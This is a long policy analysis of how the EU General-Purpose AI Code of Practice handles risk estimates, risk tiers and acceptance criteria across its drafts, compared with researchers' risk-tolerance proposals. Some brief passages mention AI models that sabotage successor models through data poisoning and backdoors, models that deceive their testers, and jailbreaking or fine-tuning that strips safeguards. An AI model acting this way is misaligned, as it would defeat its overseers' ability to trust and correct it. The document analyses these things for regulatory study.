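This reply works best for cyber risk, where researchers can measure at least some of the steps. They have no record of past cases of loss of control, and Ziosi and colleagues note that developers can also learn little from capability tests about harms to fundamental rights. A developer can still set a limit of "no more than a 1% chance a year" for such a harm, but it has no dependable way to derive a test score from that limit. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still listed tying acceptance criteria to actual harm as an open problem.

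Another objection is that general-purpose AI resembles electricity, because its maker cannot foresee or take responsibility for everything people do with it. Koessler and colleagues reply that the law already limits responsibility in such cases, because causing a harm is not enough to make someone liable for it. A regulator could likewise restrict the tolerance to certain harms. They find the case for applying a tolerance strongest for single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no other company that built on the model could be held accountable instead.

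### Would companies game the estimates?

When a risk estimate determines whether a product may go on sale, its developer has a reason to keep that estimate low. Under the formula, a few changes that are each well within the range of honest disagreement could remove the need for mitigations. Suppose an honest estimate of an attack's success rate with the AI model is 5%, so mitigations must remove half of the rise. If the staff lower their estimates for five of the attack's steps by a tenth each, the estimated success rate falls to just under 3%. The rise is then less than 1 point, and the provider needs no mitigations.

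Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to use more varied and external assessors. Regulators could also require a separate assessor for each step, which would make it harder for any one assessor to steer the final result. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate the chance of acquiring the pathogen and another the chance of releasing it. But separate assessors might picture different attacks. In the malware experiment, experts made slightly different assumptions even when answering the same question, and Murray and colleagues concluded that scenarios need more detail. The assessors would therefore need to share a detailed scenario, but they would not need to see the combined estimate from earlier steps.

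Capability thresholds do not avoid the problem. A company without a risk tolerance can set its threshold at 40-hour challenges instead of eight-hour ones without contradicting any estimate. If it had a tolerance, it would have to defend specific figures for the number of groups, the success of each step and the effect of its safeguards, any of which another expert could challenge.

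## What did companies and reviewers say, and how did the text change?

No version of the Code strictly required providers to put their risk estimates into numbers, but the March 2025 draft required them to do so where this was "possible and appropriate", and to name a level of risk they considered unacceptable. The final text of July 2025 has neither requirement. It is stricter than the drafts in other respects, because it makes risk modelling compulsory and lets a provider go ahead with a model only if it has found the risks acceptable.

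The Code's thirteen chairs and vice-chairs published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) in November, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) on 19 December and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) on 11 March. They received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. The second draft came out three weeks after comments on the first closed, and the drafters warned that they might not yet have got round to the passages they left unchanged. An unchanged passage is therefore not evidence that they considered and rejected a criticism.

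The second and third drafts contain boxes in which the drafters explain their main changes. In some boxes, they credit feedback from stakeholders without naming anyone. The final chapter has no such boxes, so the reasons for the changes between March and July mostly have to be inferred.

| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk modelling | "robust risk analysis methodologies" | methods "such as risk modelling" | "such as risk modelling or threat modelling" | compulsory, with "at least state-of-the-art" methods |
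| Risk estimate | the probability of harm through each pathway | "quantitative as well as qualitative, as appropriate" | in numbers where "possible and appropriate" | "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative" |
| Compulsory tier | "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards" | "unacceptable", potentially without mitigations | "unacceptable", particularly without mitigations | one that has "not been reached by the model" |
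| Decision | the provider sets conditions for stopping, with cost-benefit analysis as a possible way round them | the provider sets conditions for stopping | a comparison with the criteria will "inform the decision" | go ahead only if the risks are acceptable |

### Pathways to harm

In the first draft, a provider had to identify the pathways by which its model could cause harm. The second draft named risk modelling as one way to do this. In the third draft, in March, the drafters moved risk modelling to the step in which providers write their scenarios, and said that risk modelling and threat modelling could be useful but were not mandatory. Risk modelling became a separate, compulsory step only in July.

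The change is smaller than it looks, because risk modelling under the Code consists of specifying pathways to harm, and every draft required that in some form. The March draft required each scenario to include the "pathways to harm" and the sources of the risk. But the provider's methods only had to be "appropriate", so a short discussion among staff might have been enough. The July standard gives the AI Office stronger grounds to object that a provider ignored a better method.

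The March draft also required at least one scenario for each risk, while the final text requires an appropriate number. One is a very low minimum, given that SaferAI wrote nine for cyber offence alone, and a provider that wrote only one could now fall short of the requirement even though it would have met the draft's minimum. But anyone can check a fixed minimum, whereas the AI Office and a provider may argue for a long time about what number is appropriate.

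The definition of "state of the art" also changed. In the second draft, state-of-the-art evaluation methods were those that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best indicators. By March the drafters had moved the definition to the glossary and taken industry consensus and AI Office guidance into account. The final definition refers to the forefront of the field, so it no longer identifies a group whose opinion would settle a dispute.

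### How close the drafts came to requiring numbers

The November draft required providers to identify the probability of harm through each pathway, without specifying how to express it. The December draft required them to use rigorous techniques to estimate the level of risk, with or without numbers.

The March draft made numerical risk estimates the default. For selected risks, a provider also had to use "best efforts" to express its estimates through systemic risk indicators, which are quantitative metrics of how close a model is to the next tier. A provider could express an estimate in words if numbers were inadequate, but only if it could still compare the result with its acceptance criteria. In either case, it had to justify its choice in the Model Report.

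In the extortion scenario, a provider that had calculated EUR 20 million of extra damage could hardly have claimed under the March rule that a number was impossible. To report only "moderate", it would have had to argue that the number was inappropriate. Under the final text, it may write "moderate" without explaining why it chose a word over a number, although it still has to explain its results. But the March rule might have discouraged companies from attempting the calculation, because a provider that had never tried could more easily have claimed that numbers were not possible.

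The third draft, from March, gave three examples of what a risk estimate could look like. It could be a percentage chance of causing a given loss in euros, a description of what the model enables, such as an expert developing a new kind of threat, or merely "a compilation of model evaluation results and other information collected". A provider might therefore have submitted a set of hacking scores as its risk estimate. The final text is less strict about the format of the estimate, but such scores are no longer enough because Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of both probability and severity, if only in words.

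The safety margin requirement changed in a similar way. The March draft required providers to try to use a quantitative margin, such as a percentage, where possible. Otherwise, they could set their milestones conservatively or put more effort into drawing out the model's abilities. The final text requires an appropriate margin, without favouring a quantitative one.

When the drafters dropped the preference for numbers, they did not explain why. They may have doubted that the science could support it, since in March they described the state of the art in systemic risk assessment as "under-developed". Companies may also have objected. The published drafts do not show which explanation is right.

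The first draft, in November, already contained systemic risk indicators. The drafters left them out in December and wrote in March that they had reintroduced them to connect the risk estimate with the decision on acceptance. The March indicators resemble the key risk indicators that Campos and colleagues had proposed a month earlier. Since the November draft came out before that proposal, the resemblance may reflect a common background in risk management rather than the researchers' influence.

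### What became of the performance indicators

The December draft had a feature that neither the March draft nor the final text kept. Under many measures, the drafters listed potential key performance indicators (KPIs), which would have shown by a number whether a provider was doing what it had promised. They described the KPIs as preliminary and asked for comments on them. Four of the KPIs in the second draft show how they would have worked, and it is not difficult to think of ways round them:

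| What the KPI measured | Target | A way to meet it without reducing risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share of identified risks with an unacceptable tier and an explanation of it | 100% | Set the tier so high that no model will reach it |
| Share of evaluations for the highest tier that are state of the art | 80% | Leave the weaker evaluations out of the report |
| Share of evaluations for the highest tier that someone has reproduced | 50% | Choose simple tests that are easy to repeat |
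| Average number of kinds of evidence that do not depend on the model, for the highest tier | 2 | Add a superficial web search |

Suppose a provider reports ten evaluations, of which seven are state of the art. Its score is 70%, below the target. If it deletes two of the other three, its score rises to 87.5%, but the AI Office has less information.

The drafters gave essentially this reason for removing many of the KPIs. They wrote in the third draft that the KPIs for evaluations, exploratory research and several other measures were vulnerable to "specification gaming", or satisfying the letter of a target while defeating its purpose. They dropped another KPI, which counted engineering hours, because it did not suit the size and structure of many providers. They also told readers not to expect KPIs in the final Code and said they had sharpened the reporting duties instead. In the boxes, the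 drafters do not attribute their concern about gaming to any comment.

Their reasoning applies less well to some of the other KPIs. One KPI would have measured the share of risks for which the Model Report compares the level of risk with and without mitigations, with a target of 100%. A provider could make a poor comparison, but it could not improve its score by leaving a risk out. Measure 7.3 keeps this idea as an ordinary duty, which suggests that removing the percentage made little difference.

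The KPIs would have made it easier to check whether a provider had followed the procedure, but none would have limited how much risk a provider could accept. The December draft listed no KPIs under the commitments on identifying, analysing and evaluating risks. A provider could have met every target and still have accepted EUR 5 billion of extortion damage a year.

### From an unacceptable tier to an unreached one

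The drafters began with tiers "of severity", which sorted dangerous capabilities and other sources of risk by how serious they were. At least one tier had to be intolerable without safeguards. In a list of open questions, they asked what the tiers should be and whether a standard was already emerging. They also asked whether the word "severity" was confusing, since severity is only one part of the AI Act's definition of risk. In December they renamed them "risk tiers".

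The second draft went furthest towards a common limit. It contained two provisions that would have restricted a provider's choice:

- Where possible, tiers had to be on "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories".
- A provider had to follow any available guidance from the AI Office, including on "the choice of unacceptable level of risk".

The second provision could have let a public authority influence the limit directly. If the AI Office had advised that no model should add more than EUR 30 million of extortion damage a year, a signatory with a limit of EUR 2 billion would have had to explain why its limit was so much higher. Nobody can know whether the AI Office would have issued such guidance, and it might well have been reluctant to choose a figure.

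In March the drafters removed the common scale because it contradicted providers' freedom to define tiers in different ways. The conflict was real, since one provider could define its tiers by capabilities and another by expected harm, but the drafters could also have resolved it by restricting that freedom. They also weakened the reference to guidance. Acceptance criteria now had to align with best practices endorsed by recognised international bodies or expert groups, "or AI Office guidance where available", and the draft no longer mentioned guidance on the unacceptable level. The final Measure 4.1 includes neither the common scale nor the reference to guidance.

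The drafters did credit outside comments for one change to the tiers. Under the second draft, in December, providers needed tiers for every systemic risk they identified. Under the third, in March, they needed them only for the selected risks, because stakeholders had told the drafters that tiers might not suit the others. The change matters most for large-scale illegal discrimination, which was on the compulsory list in the first two drafts but is not among the four specified risks in the final text. Providers may now judge that risk by other criteria, if they identify it as systemic at all.

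The word "unacceptable" stayed in the text until March, but by then it had two meanings. The drafters gave two partial examples of a risk tier, and stressed that they did not endorse the content. The first tier covered models that could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at or below the cost of human experts. A model was not to reach this tier without level 4 security on RAND's scale, and the drafters said such security did not exist yet. The second tier, which a model was not to reach at all, covered models that sabotaged future models by poisoning their training data and inserting backdoors (hidden ways to control them).

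Under the earlier wording, a provider could have had a model in an "unacceptable" tier whose risks were acceptable because its safeguards were good enough. The final text avoids this contradiction because a tier now mainly describes what a model can do, and the provider decides separately whether the risk is acceptable after applying the mitigations. This may be why the drafters changed the wording, but they did not publish a reason.

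The new wording still has a drawback. The March draft required a provider to commit to a point at which the risk would be too high, at least without safeguards, whereas the final text only requires it to define a tier that its model has not yet reached. The AI Office can therefore no longer simply ask which tier the provider considers unacceptable, and has to work this out from the provider's explanation of how it uses the tiers.

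The final text requires more than the March draft when a model has already passed its provider's highest tier. Suppose a provider has cyber tiers at eight-hour and 40-hour hacking challenges, has labelled the second unacceptable without strong safeguards, and has a model that can solve 50-hour challenges. Under the March draft, it could have kept just those two tiers and relied on its safeguards. It now has to define a third tier beyond 50 hours and forecast when its models will reach it. This helps with planning because the provider always has a higher tier to prepare for as its models improve.

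Two further changes shifted the tiers' focus from harm towards capabilities. The March draft allowed a provider to define a tier by expected harm alone, whereas the final text requires each tier to mention capabilities. The March draft also required the provider to explain how each tier related to a harmful outcome, for example through a scenario. The final text drops this explicit duty. The general duty to justify the criteria can still require such an explanation, but a provider has more room to dispute that it does.

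An earlier change may explain this preference for capabilities. The December draft required forecasts of when a model would reach each tier. Stakeholders replied that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict than capabilities, so in March the drafters limited the forecasts to capabilities. The same reasoning may have led them to base the tiers on capabilities too. But it applies less well to tiers, because a company can choose how much damage it would tolerate without predicting when the damage will happen.

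Companies had to prepare for the Code while its text was still changing. METR based the first version of its template framework on the third draft, then revised it in August to follow the final chapter. The August version's cyber tier, which describes automated attacks at about the cost of human experts or less, is close to an example the drafters gave in March. A company that adopts such a tier may therefore be using language that the drafters offered only to illustrate the structure.

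### The decision to go ahead

The first draft required providers to set conditions under which they would stop developing or releasing a model. They could then continue through better mitigations "or through the presentation of a cost-benefit analysis". The cost-benefit option would have let a provider release a model with intolerable risk if it judged the benefits large enough. The December draft dropped this option but encouraged providers to consider the benefits of a release. Benefits do not appear in the final Measures 4.1 and 4.2, although a provider could still cite benefits when it justifies its criteria.

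Under the March draft, the provider would compare its risk analysis with its criteria and use the comparison to "inform" its decision. If the risk was unacceptable, the provider had to take appropriate steps to make it acceptable. For a model already on the market, these could include restricting or withdrawing the model, or "otherwise" addressing the risk. The final text allows a provider to go ahead only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, which is probably the most important way the text became stricter after March.

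The final text is stricter than the March draft about what a provider must do after deciding whether risks are acceptable, but looser about how it makes that decision. The March draft required providers to produce risk estimates that were comparable with their acceptance criteria, and to compare the two. The final text only requires them to take the information from their risk analysis into account. CSET describes providers as comparing their estimates with their criteria, which fits the March draft better than the text that companies signed.

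The drafts also included the idea of reducing risks that were already tolerable, as nuclear operators must do between the two British limits. The November draft required providers to describe how they would minimise risk even below the intolerable level. Under the March draft, a provider that found a risk acceptable still had to consider whether the remaining risk called for more mitigation. Measures 4.1 and 4.2 of the final text contain no such requirement. If a provider's limit is EUR 50 million a year and its model adds EUR 45 million, neither measure requires the provider to consider whether a cheap filter could reduce this to EUR 10 million.

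The drafters reduced the role of outsiders early on. The November draft required providers to state when a decision would have input from external actors, such as the AI Office, "or require authorisation" from them. Some readers may have taken this to mean that providers needed permission. In December, in response to feedback, the drafters clarified that providers had to disclose whether outsiders were involved but did not have to involve them. The final rule is much the same.

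Feedback also led the drafters to delete a rule requiring providers to send the AI Office the same safety report they used for their own decisions. According to the second draft, respondents had argued that the rule was onerous and could harm internal decision-making. Legal departments might, for instance, have insisted on strict approval before staff could study systemic risks. The concern is reasonable, because employees write more cautiously when they expect a regulator to read their work. But the rule would have made it harder for a provider to give the AI Office a different justification from the one it gave its managers.

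The drafters also changed the rules for models that resemble earlier ones. In March, a provider could reuse an earlier assessment only for a model derived directly from a "safe originator model", which had itself been through the Code's full process and met the acceptance criteria. The drafters asked for critical feedback because they feared that a broader definition could open "a big loop-hole". The final definition, published four months later, is broader, since the new model need not derive from the reference model, and some older reference models never went through the process. The drafters added other conditions, but they evidently became more willing to accept the risk they had warned about.

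### Public comments on the drafts

The drafters received most submissions through surveys, and the boxes only summarise them. Some organisations also commented publicly, usually on the Code as a whole.

Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models, commented on the third draft in *EU AI Act*. It welcomed the acceptance criteria because they would make the process behind release decisions more transparent. It also praised the scientific standards for evidence and the use of data on past incidents in the risk estimate. Its main complaints were about other parts of the draft. It said the drafters had "enshrined" two of the categories of systemic risk it considered most problematic. It also said they had reduced transparency requirements overall, which worried it on behalf of smaller developers and other small organisations.

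Hugging Face welcomed disclosure of how a company decides, which is different from supporting the company's freedom to choose its own limit. A provider can be fully open about a criterion that is far too lax. Under the final Code, much of the explanation goes to the AI Office and not to the public, so this transparency may benefit the regulator more than smaller developers.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, also responded to the third draft. Its director, Gaia Marcus, compared general-purpose models to car engines. She argued that regulators set safety standards for the engine instead of separately certifying every vehicle model built with it. This is a good argument for placing duties on the model's developer, whose mistakes may spread to thousands of products. But the comparison reflects less well on the acceptance criteria, because providers write their own under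 the Code, whereas engine manufacturers have to meet a standard set by someone else.

Other comments mainly show how unsettled the text was. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Miles Brundage suggested that readers new to the subject might wait for the third draft. He added that only some of the points he and Dean Ball, another writer on AI policy, had made about the first draft still applied to the second.

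None of these public comments can be matched to a particular change in the provisions on risk. The drafters' boxes are better evidence. They show that feedback led to narrower tiers, narrower forecasts and a clearer statement that outsiders need not be involved. Each of these changes made compliance easier, but the boxes summarise hundreds of submissions in a sentence or two without identifying who asked for what, so they do not show that industry was behind the changes.

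### Signing and refusing

When companies announced in July 2025 whether they would sign the Code, they said little about how to estimate risk or how much of it to accept. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the company would not sign because of legal uncertainties and measures that went far beyond the AI Act. The second complaint could cover the acceptance criteria, since Article 55 of the Act does not include any, but he did not mention them specifically.

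Google's Kent Walker announced that the company would sign but warned about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. The trade secrets concern relates to what a provider has to report, not to the level of risk. xAI supported the safety chapter but objected to other parts of the Act and the Code, especially the rules on copyright. Anthropic welcomed the required frameworks and pointed to its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which had linked safeguards to capability thresholds since 2023.

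Companies had few complaints about the acceptance criteria, which is unsurprising because they would write the criteria themselves. Signing commits a company to have criteria and justify them, but not to any particular limit, so the list of signatories doesn't show agreement about how much risk is acceptable.

Reviewers outside the companies paid more attention to this freedom. CSET supports setting criteria in advance, while Gardhouse and colleagues worry about broad discretion. These views are compatible, since a criterion set in advance can still be too lax.

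### Flexibility for a young science

The main argument for flexibility is that nobody yet knows the best way to measure these risks. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the chairs stressed the need to balance clear commitments with freedom to adapt as the technology evolves. They had warned in December that a fixed list of mitigations could become outdated or even counterproductive. The history of the KPIs supports their view, as does experts' wide disagreement about what a hacking test implies for real attacks. If the drafters had written a threshold on a particular test into the Code, advances in models might have made it obsolete within months.

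A common scale could also have been a bad one. If every provider had to measure cyber risk by the length of the hacking challenges a model can solve, all of them might neglect how much a model helps human criminals. If providers use different approaches, one may notice what another has missed.

The drafters' own principles, however, called for specific measures that were hard to circumvent and did not use proxies unnecessarily. A capability is a proxy for risk, and a provider that can choose both the capability and the threshold can pick ones that will not delay its products. Without a common scale, lax providers are also harder to spot. If one provider defines its tier by an eight-hour challenge and another by "significant help to a moderately skilled group", the AI Office cannot easily tell which of them accepts more risk.

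The immaturity of the science is a persuasive reason to let providers choose their methods, but a much weaker reason to let them choose the limit. With better experiments, a provider could estimate how much extortion damage its model will add, but it could not determine from them whether the victims should have to bear that damage. The drafters could have left the choice of methods to providers and kept the December provision on guidance about the unacceptable level of risk, and the AI Office could have waited to use that provision until the estimates were good enough.

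Uncertainty about a risk is a good reason for the AI Office to delay setting a limit, or to state it as a range, but it does not explain why the company with the most to gain from a release should set the limit in the meantime. A defender of the final text could argue that a limit is of little use when estimates of the same risk differ tenfold, and that a premature figure might have given companies a false sense of safety.

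## How much of the researchers' proposal did the Code adopt?

The Code has counterparts to most parts of the researchers' scheme, but not to its starting point, a stated risk tolerance. The table compares the Code's final text with the proposal by Campos and colleagues, the stricter of the scheme's two main versions.

| Element | Campos and colleagues | Final Code | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated risk tolerance | A maximum probability and severity per unit of time, ideally from a regulator | Measure 4.1: the provider's own criteria, with no stated maximum | Absent |
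| KRI thresholds | Scores on capability tests, plus indicators from outside the company | Measure 4.1: measurable tiers based on capabilities | Adopted |
| KCI thresholds | A measurable level that mitigations must reach | Appendix 3.3: tests of how well mitigations work, with no level to reach | In weaker form |
| Pairing of the two | A KCI threshold for every KRI threshold | Measure 1.1: a "high-level description" of the mitigations for each tier | In weaker form |
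| Risk model behind the pairing | Shows that each pair keeps the risk within the tolerance | Measure 3.3: compulsory, but with no duty to derive tiers or mitigations from it | In weaker form |
| Probability and severity estimates | A number for probability, and preferably for severity | Measure 3.4: both for every systemic risk, in words if the provider prefers | In weaker form |
| Safety margin | Upper-bound estimates of what the model can do | Measure 4.1: an allowance for error and change in risk sources, assessments and mitigations | Adopted |
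| Duty to halt | Development stops if mitigations cannot reach the KCI threshold | Measure 4.2: development, release and use only if the risks are acceptable | Adopted |

### Thresholds without a tolerance

Under the Code, a provider could adopt only part of the fictional Cybench rule from Campos and colleagues. It could copy the 60% score into its Framework as a risk tier, with level 3 security as the mitigation, and omit the 1% limit on the yearly risk of very large economic damage. That limit is the only part of the rule that explains why the score is 60% and not 40% or 80%.

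The Code arguably contains an implied risk tolerance, but that hardly counts as adopting the written one that Campos and colleagues proposed. In the European Commission's text, each tier corresponds to some level of systemic risk, so a provider that releases models up to a certain tier has accepted some probability of some harm. Every AI company had already done that before the Code. Campos and colleagues complain that developers set their tolerance implicitly, through their choice of mitigations, in a way that is "illegible to most third-parties", and they proposed a written tolerance to end this practice.

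The omission also makes it harder to choose mitigations. In their 2026 survey of open problems, Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies find mitigations harder to justify and calibrate when their thresholds describe capabilities instead of harm. If a provider knows only that its model has reached a capability tier, it cannot work out whether its filter should block 90% or 99% of harmful requests.

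The tiers work like KRI thresholds, because once a test shows that the model has reached one, the provider must have certain mitigations in place. The Code follows the proposal less closely on external KRIs, such as the use of language models in cybercrime. It treats the number and motivation of malicious actors only as a possible source of risk and does not require providers to set a threshold for either.

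### Safeguards with no set target

Appendix 3.3 comes closest to requiring a KCI for misuse. It requires providers to evaluate how effective their safety mitigations are, including when people attack them. An attacker might word requests to get around the model's safeguards (jailbreaking) or train the model further to remove them (fine-tuning).

The more a provider relies on a mitigation when it accepts a risk, the more broadly and deeply it must test that mitigation. For example, a provider needs little evidence about its malware filter if its model can barely write malware, but a lot if it would consider the model too dangerous without the filter.

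The provider must consider whether its mitigations work as planned and whether anyone has circumvented, deactivated or subverted them. It must also consider how likely their effectiveness is to change, which a single test cannot show. Suppose a model would raise the success rate in the extortion scenario by 6 points without safeguards, and the safeguards remove 75% of this rise. The extra damage is then EUR 30 million a year, which equals the tolerance in the earlier example. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a new jailbreak spreads just after release and cuts the 75% to 25%. The extra damage would be EUR 90 million a year if that happened, so the expected extra damage at the time of release is EUR 42 million a year. Campos and colleagues address this problem by having developers monitor KCIs continuously after release.

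Appendix 3.3 does not require the provider to set a target for its mitigations. Measure 5.1 requires them to be "sufficiently robust" without specifying how robust that is. If another model would raise the success rate by 3 points and its safeguards remove 40% of the rise, EUR 36 million of extra damage remains. Under the researchers' scheme, a developer with a tolerance of EUR 30 million would need safeguards that remove at least 50%, so it would have to stop. Under the Code, the provider has to measure how much of the rise its safeguards remove, but decides for itself whether 40% is enough.

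Campos and colleagues want each developer to derive the target from its own risk model. The drafters could have required every provider to choose a target in advance without writing a fixed one into the Code. There are good reasons to leave a fixed target out, since attackers keep finding new methods and providers could tune their filters to a known test. That kind of gaming led the drafters to drop many of their performance indicators.

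The Code does set something like a common minimum for protection against model theft. Under Measure 6.1, a provider must specify which attackers its security should withstand, and these must include insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary describes the outside attackers as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to EUR 1 million and major attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. Campos and colleagues similarly suggest security levels based on who could steal the model.

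Even this minimum is incomplete as a KCI threshold, because the Code does not specify how reliably the defences must hold against such a group. The Code also exempts providers from the security commitment for models less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing them.

### Margins and stopping

The Code requires a broader safety margin than the original proposal. Campos and colleagues want evaluations that give an upper bound on the model's capabilities, which allows for one kind of error. The Code's margin must also allow for safeguards that fail and for changes after the assessment. After the Code came out, SaferAI turned the proposal into scoring criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and added that thresholds should include safety margins, which brought the researchers' position closer to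 the Code's.

The duty to halt is also broader in the Code, since it covers a provider's own use of a model and risks that can be expected to become unacceptable soon. However, the researchers' version is easier to check, because an outsider who knows a developer's thresholds and test results can tell whether the developer has to stop. Under the Code's Measure 4.2, the duty depends on whether the provider itself concludes that a risk is unacceptable, and two providers may reach different conclusions from the same results.

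### Could a provider follow the whole scheme?

A provider could follow the researchers' scheme in full and comply with the Code, because almost every part fits into documents the provider must write anyway. The tolerance would support the justification under Measure 4.1, and the KRI thresholds would serve as tiers. The KCI thresholds would make the description of mitigations more precise than Measure 1.1 requires. Measure 4.1 expressly allows risk estimates in the tiers, and Measure 3.4 accepts a probability distribution. Signatories also recognise in a recital that methods which achieve equal or better safety more efficiently merit consideration for wider use.

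The best argument against this view is that the scheme alone would not meet all of the Code's requirements. Campos and colleagues let a developer exclude a known risk if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, whereas the Code requires tiers for all four specified risks. A developer might also base its KRI for loss of control on a propensity, such as how often the model deceives its testers, but the Code's tiers have to mention a capability. A provider following the scheme would still need to define a tier that its model has not reached and forecast when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. These requirements add to the scheme but do not conflict with it.

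However, adopting the scheme would open a provider to criticism that less precise competitors avoid. If it writes a limit of EUR 30 million into its Framework and then releases the model that adds EUR 36 million, it has plainly broken its own criterion. A competitor that accepts any cyber risk up to "moderate" could release an identical model and claim to have been consistent. The main incentive for a provider to be precise is that a stated tolerance makes its criteria easier to justify to the AI Office.

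### Would capability tiers and verbal estimates be enough?

A provider that wants to avoid numbers for harm has strong support in the wording, since tiers need not include risk estimates and an estimate may be a single word. The drafters set exact numbers elsewhere, so they probably left out a numerical tolerance on purpose. For example, a provider must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the standard security measures include encryption of at least 256 bits for stored parameters.

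The opposing argument rests on the provider's duty to justify its criteria. A provider might set a tier at eight-hour hacking challenges in its Framework and describe the cyber risk as "moderate" in its Model Report. If nothing connects the two, the AI Office cannot tell why a model just below the tier is safe enough to release.

A provider can probably comply without giving any figure for harm, but besides tiers and one-word estimates it must describe the pathways to harm, test the safeguards it relies on, apply a margin and give reasons for its criteria. It could do most of this in words. For example, it might argue that a model below the provider's tier helps experienced extortionists work faster but does not enable new groups to start, that hired testers found no reliable way past the model's refusals, and that the extra harm is comparable to the harm from hacking tools already on sale.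 An expert could dispute each claim but would still not know how much extortion the provider was prepared to accept.

### Did the researchers influence the drafters?

The clearest personal connection is Markus Anderljung, the vice-chair who co-wrote the 2024 paper on risk thresholds with Koessler and colleagues. The Code relies mainly on capability thresholds, as the paper recommended, but does not require the risk thresholds that were meant to help set them. Anderljung was one of nine people who led the work on the chapter, so little can be inferred about his own part in it from how closely the Code follows the paper.

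There is less evidence of a connection with Campos and colleagues during the drafting. None of the ten people they thank for comments on their paper was among the nine chairs and vice-chairs. The known collaboration came later. In October 2025, three months after the Code came out, Marta Ziosi, another vice-chair, published *Safety Frameworks and Standards* with Siméon Campos and others (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares companies' frameworks with international standards. Her 2026 survey had several co-authors from SaferAI, and its acknowledgements include Alexander Zacherl, a third vice-chair.

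In the statement that accompanied the chapter, the drafters mention several rounds of feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, but no research paper that they followed. The chapter names RAND's report on securing model weights as an example of relevant guidance. Campos and colleagues cite the same report for their security levels, so the chapter and their proposal may resemble each other on security because both drew on RAND.

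The link between capabilities and safeguards also predates both texts. Koessler and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2023 policy matched specific capabilities with specific safety measures. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They could define these thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates or safeguards. Six months later, the Code's first draft required a tier that was "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards". The similar wording makes the Seoul commitments a more likely source for the tiers than the proposal by Campos and colleagues, which they had not yet published.

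### Common roots in older standards

Much of what the Code and the proposal share comes from ordinary risk management. Under ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, an organisation sets its criteria, identifies and analyses its risks, compares the results with the criteria and treats the risks that need it. The Code and Campos and colleagues follow almost the same order, and Campos and colleagues compare their steps with those that Raz and Hillson (2005) found in most industries. Ziosi and colleagues point out that ISO 31000 also stresses assessing how effective existing controls are. Appendix 3.3 is based on this idea.

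The definition of risk has a different origin. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, almost exactly as ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, does. ISO 31000 defines it more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether good or bad.

The Act also gave the drafters legal reasons for two of the requirements that resemble the researchers' scheme. Article 56 calls for measures that take into account the severity and probability of systemic risks, which is enough reason to require the estimates in Measure 3.4. Article 9, on high-risk AI systems, requires both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk to be acceptable. Measure 4.1 applies the same two tests to systemic risks.

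The terms "quantitative", "semi-quantitative" and "qualitative" in Measure 3.4 predate the Code. Koessler and colleagues take them from an international standard on risk assessment techniques and use "semi-quantitative" for ranges such as 1–5%. The Code's drafters present a matrix of such ranges as quantitative, so they seem to have used the terms loosely.

The closest resemblance is in corporate governance, which has little to do with AI. A provider can fulfil Measure 8.1 by dividing responsibility for systemic risk within the company:

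- Executives in charge of research or products manage the risks that their work creates.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how the company manages risk and must not run research or product development.
- A board committee or other independent body oversees the process.
- Internal auditors, with outside help where appropriate, check that it works.

Campos and colleagues propose almost the same structure, and both texts expect senior management to set the "tone" for how staff treat risk. Campos and colleagues took the structure from general guidance on business risk and from US rules for listed companies. Those sources were just as available to the Code's drafters, so the similarity doesn't show that they copied the proposal.

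The proposal is distinctive in having developers derive pairs of measurable thresholds from a stated tolerance. A requirement to do this would be the strongest evidence of the proposal's influence, but the Code does not include one. The risk indicators in the March draft came closer, though their first version predates the proposal.

In their 2025 comparison, the closest thing to a drafter's own account, Ziosi and colleagues describe the Code and the framework by Campos and colleagues as building indirectly on both risk-management standards and companies' safety frameworks. They also recommend that future standards for frontier AI explicitly connect thresholds to severity and likelihood. According to the chapter's recitals, signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover its provisions, so providers could still adopt the connection missing from the Code through such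 a standard.

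## What acceptance criteria have signatories written?

Signatories with advanced models have mostly written thresholds for what a model can do, and some also specify a number of deaths or an amount of damage. None of the thresholds below includes a maximum probability of harm.

### Which document is the Framework?

The Framework that a company gives the AI Office may differ from its best-known safety policy. OpenAI's statement on signing the Code, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, cited its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023. But the public summary of its Framework under the Code is a newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. OpenAI also wrote this document to comply with SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework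 the foundation of its approach, so both documents apply.

Anthropic also has two documents, the Frontier Compliance Framework and the older Responsible Scaling Policy. It published the framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53. In an overview of its commitments, Anthropic says the framework also serves "other regulatory requirements", while the policy remains voluntary. In February 2026, it named the EU Code among the requirements it addresses through public documents such as the framework.

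The Frontier Compliance Framework is therefore the closest public counterpart to Anthropic's Framework under the Code. The Responsible Scaling Policy could not fill that role alone, because it has no thresholds for cyber offence or harmful manipulation. Anthropic's announcement of the Frontier Compliance Framework listed cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026 Anthropic had added harmful manipulation, so the document now covers all four risks the Code specifies.

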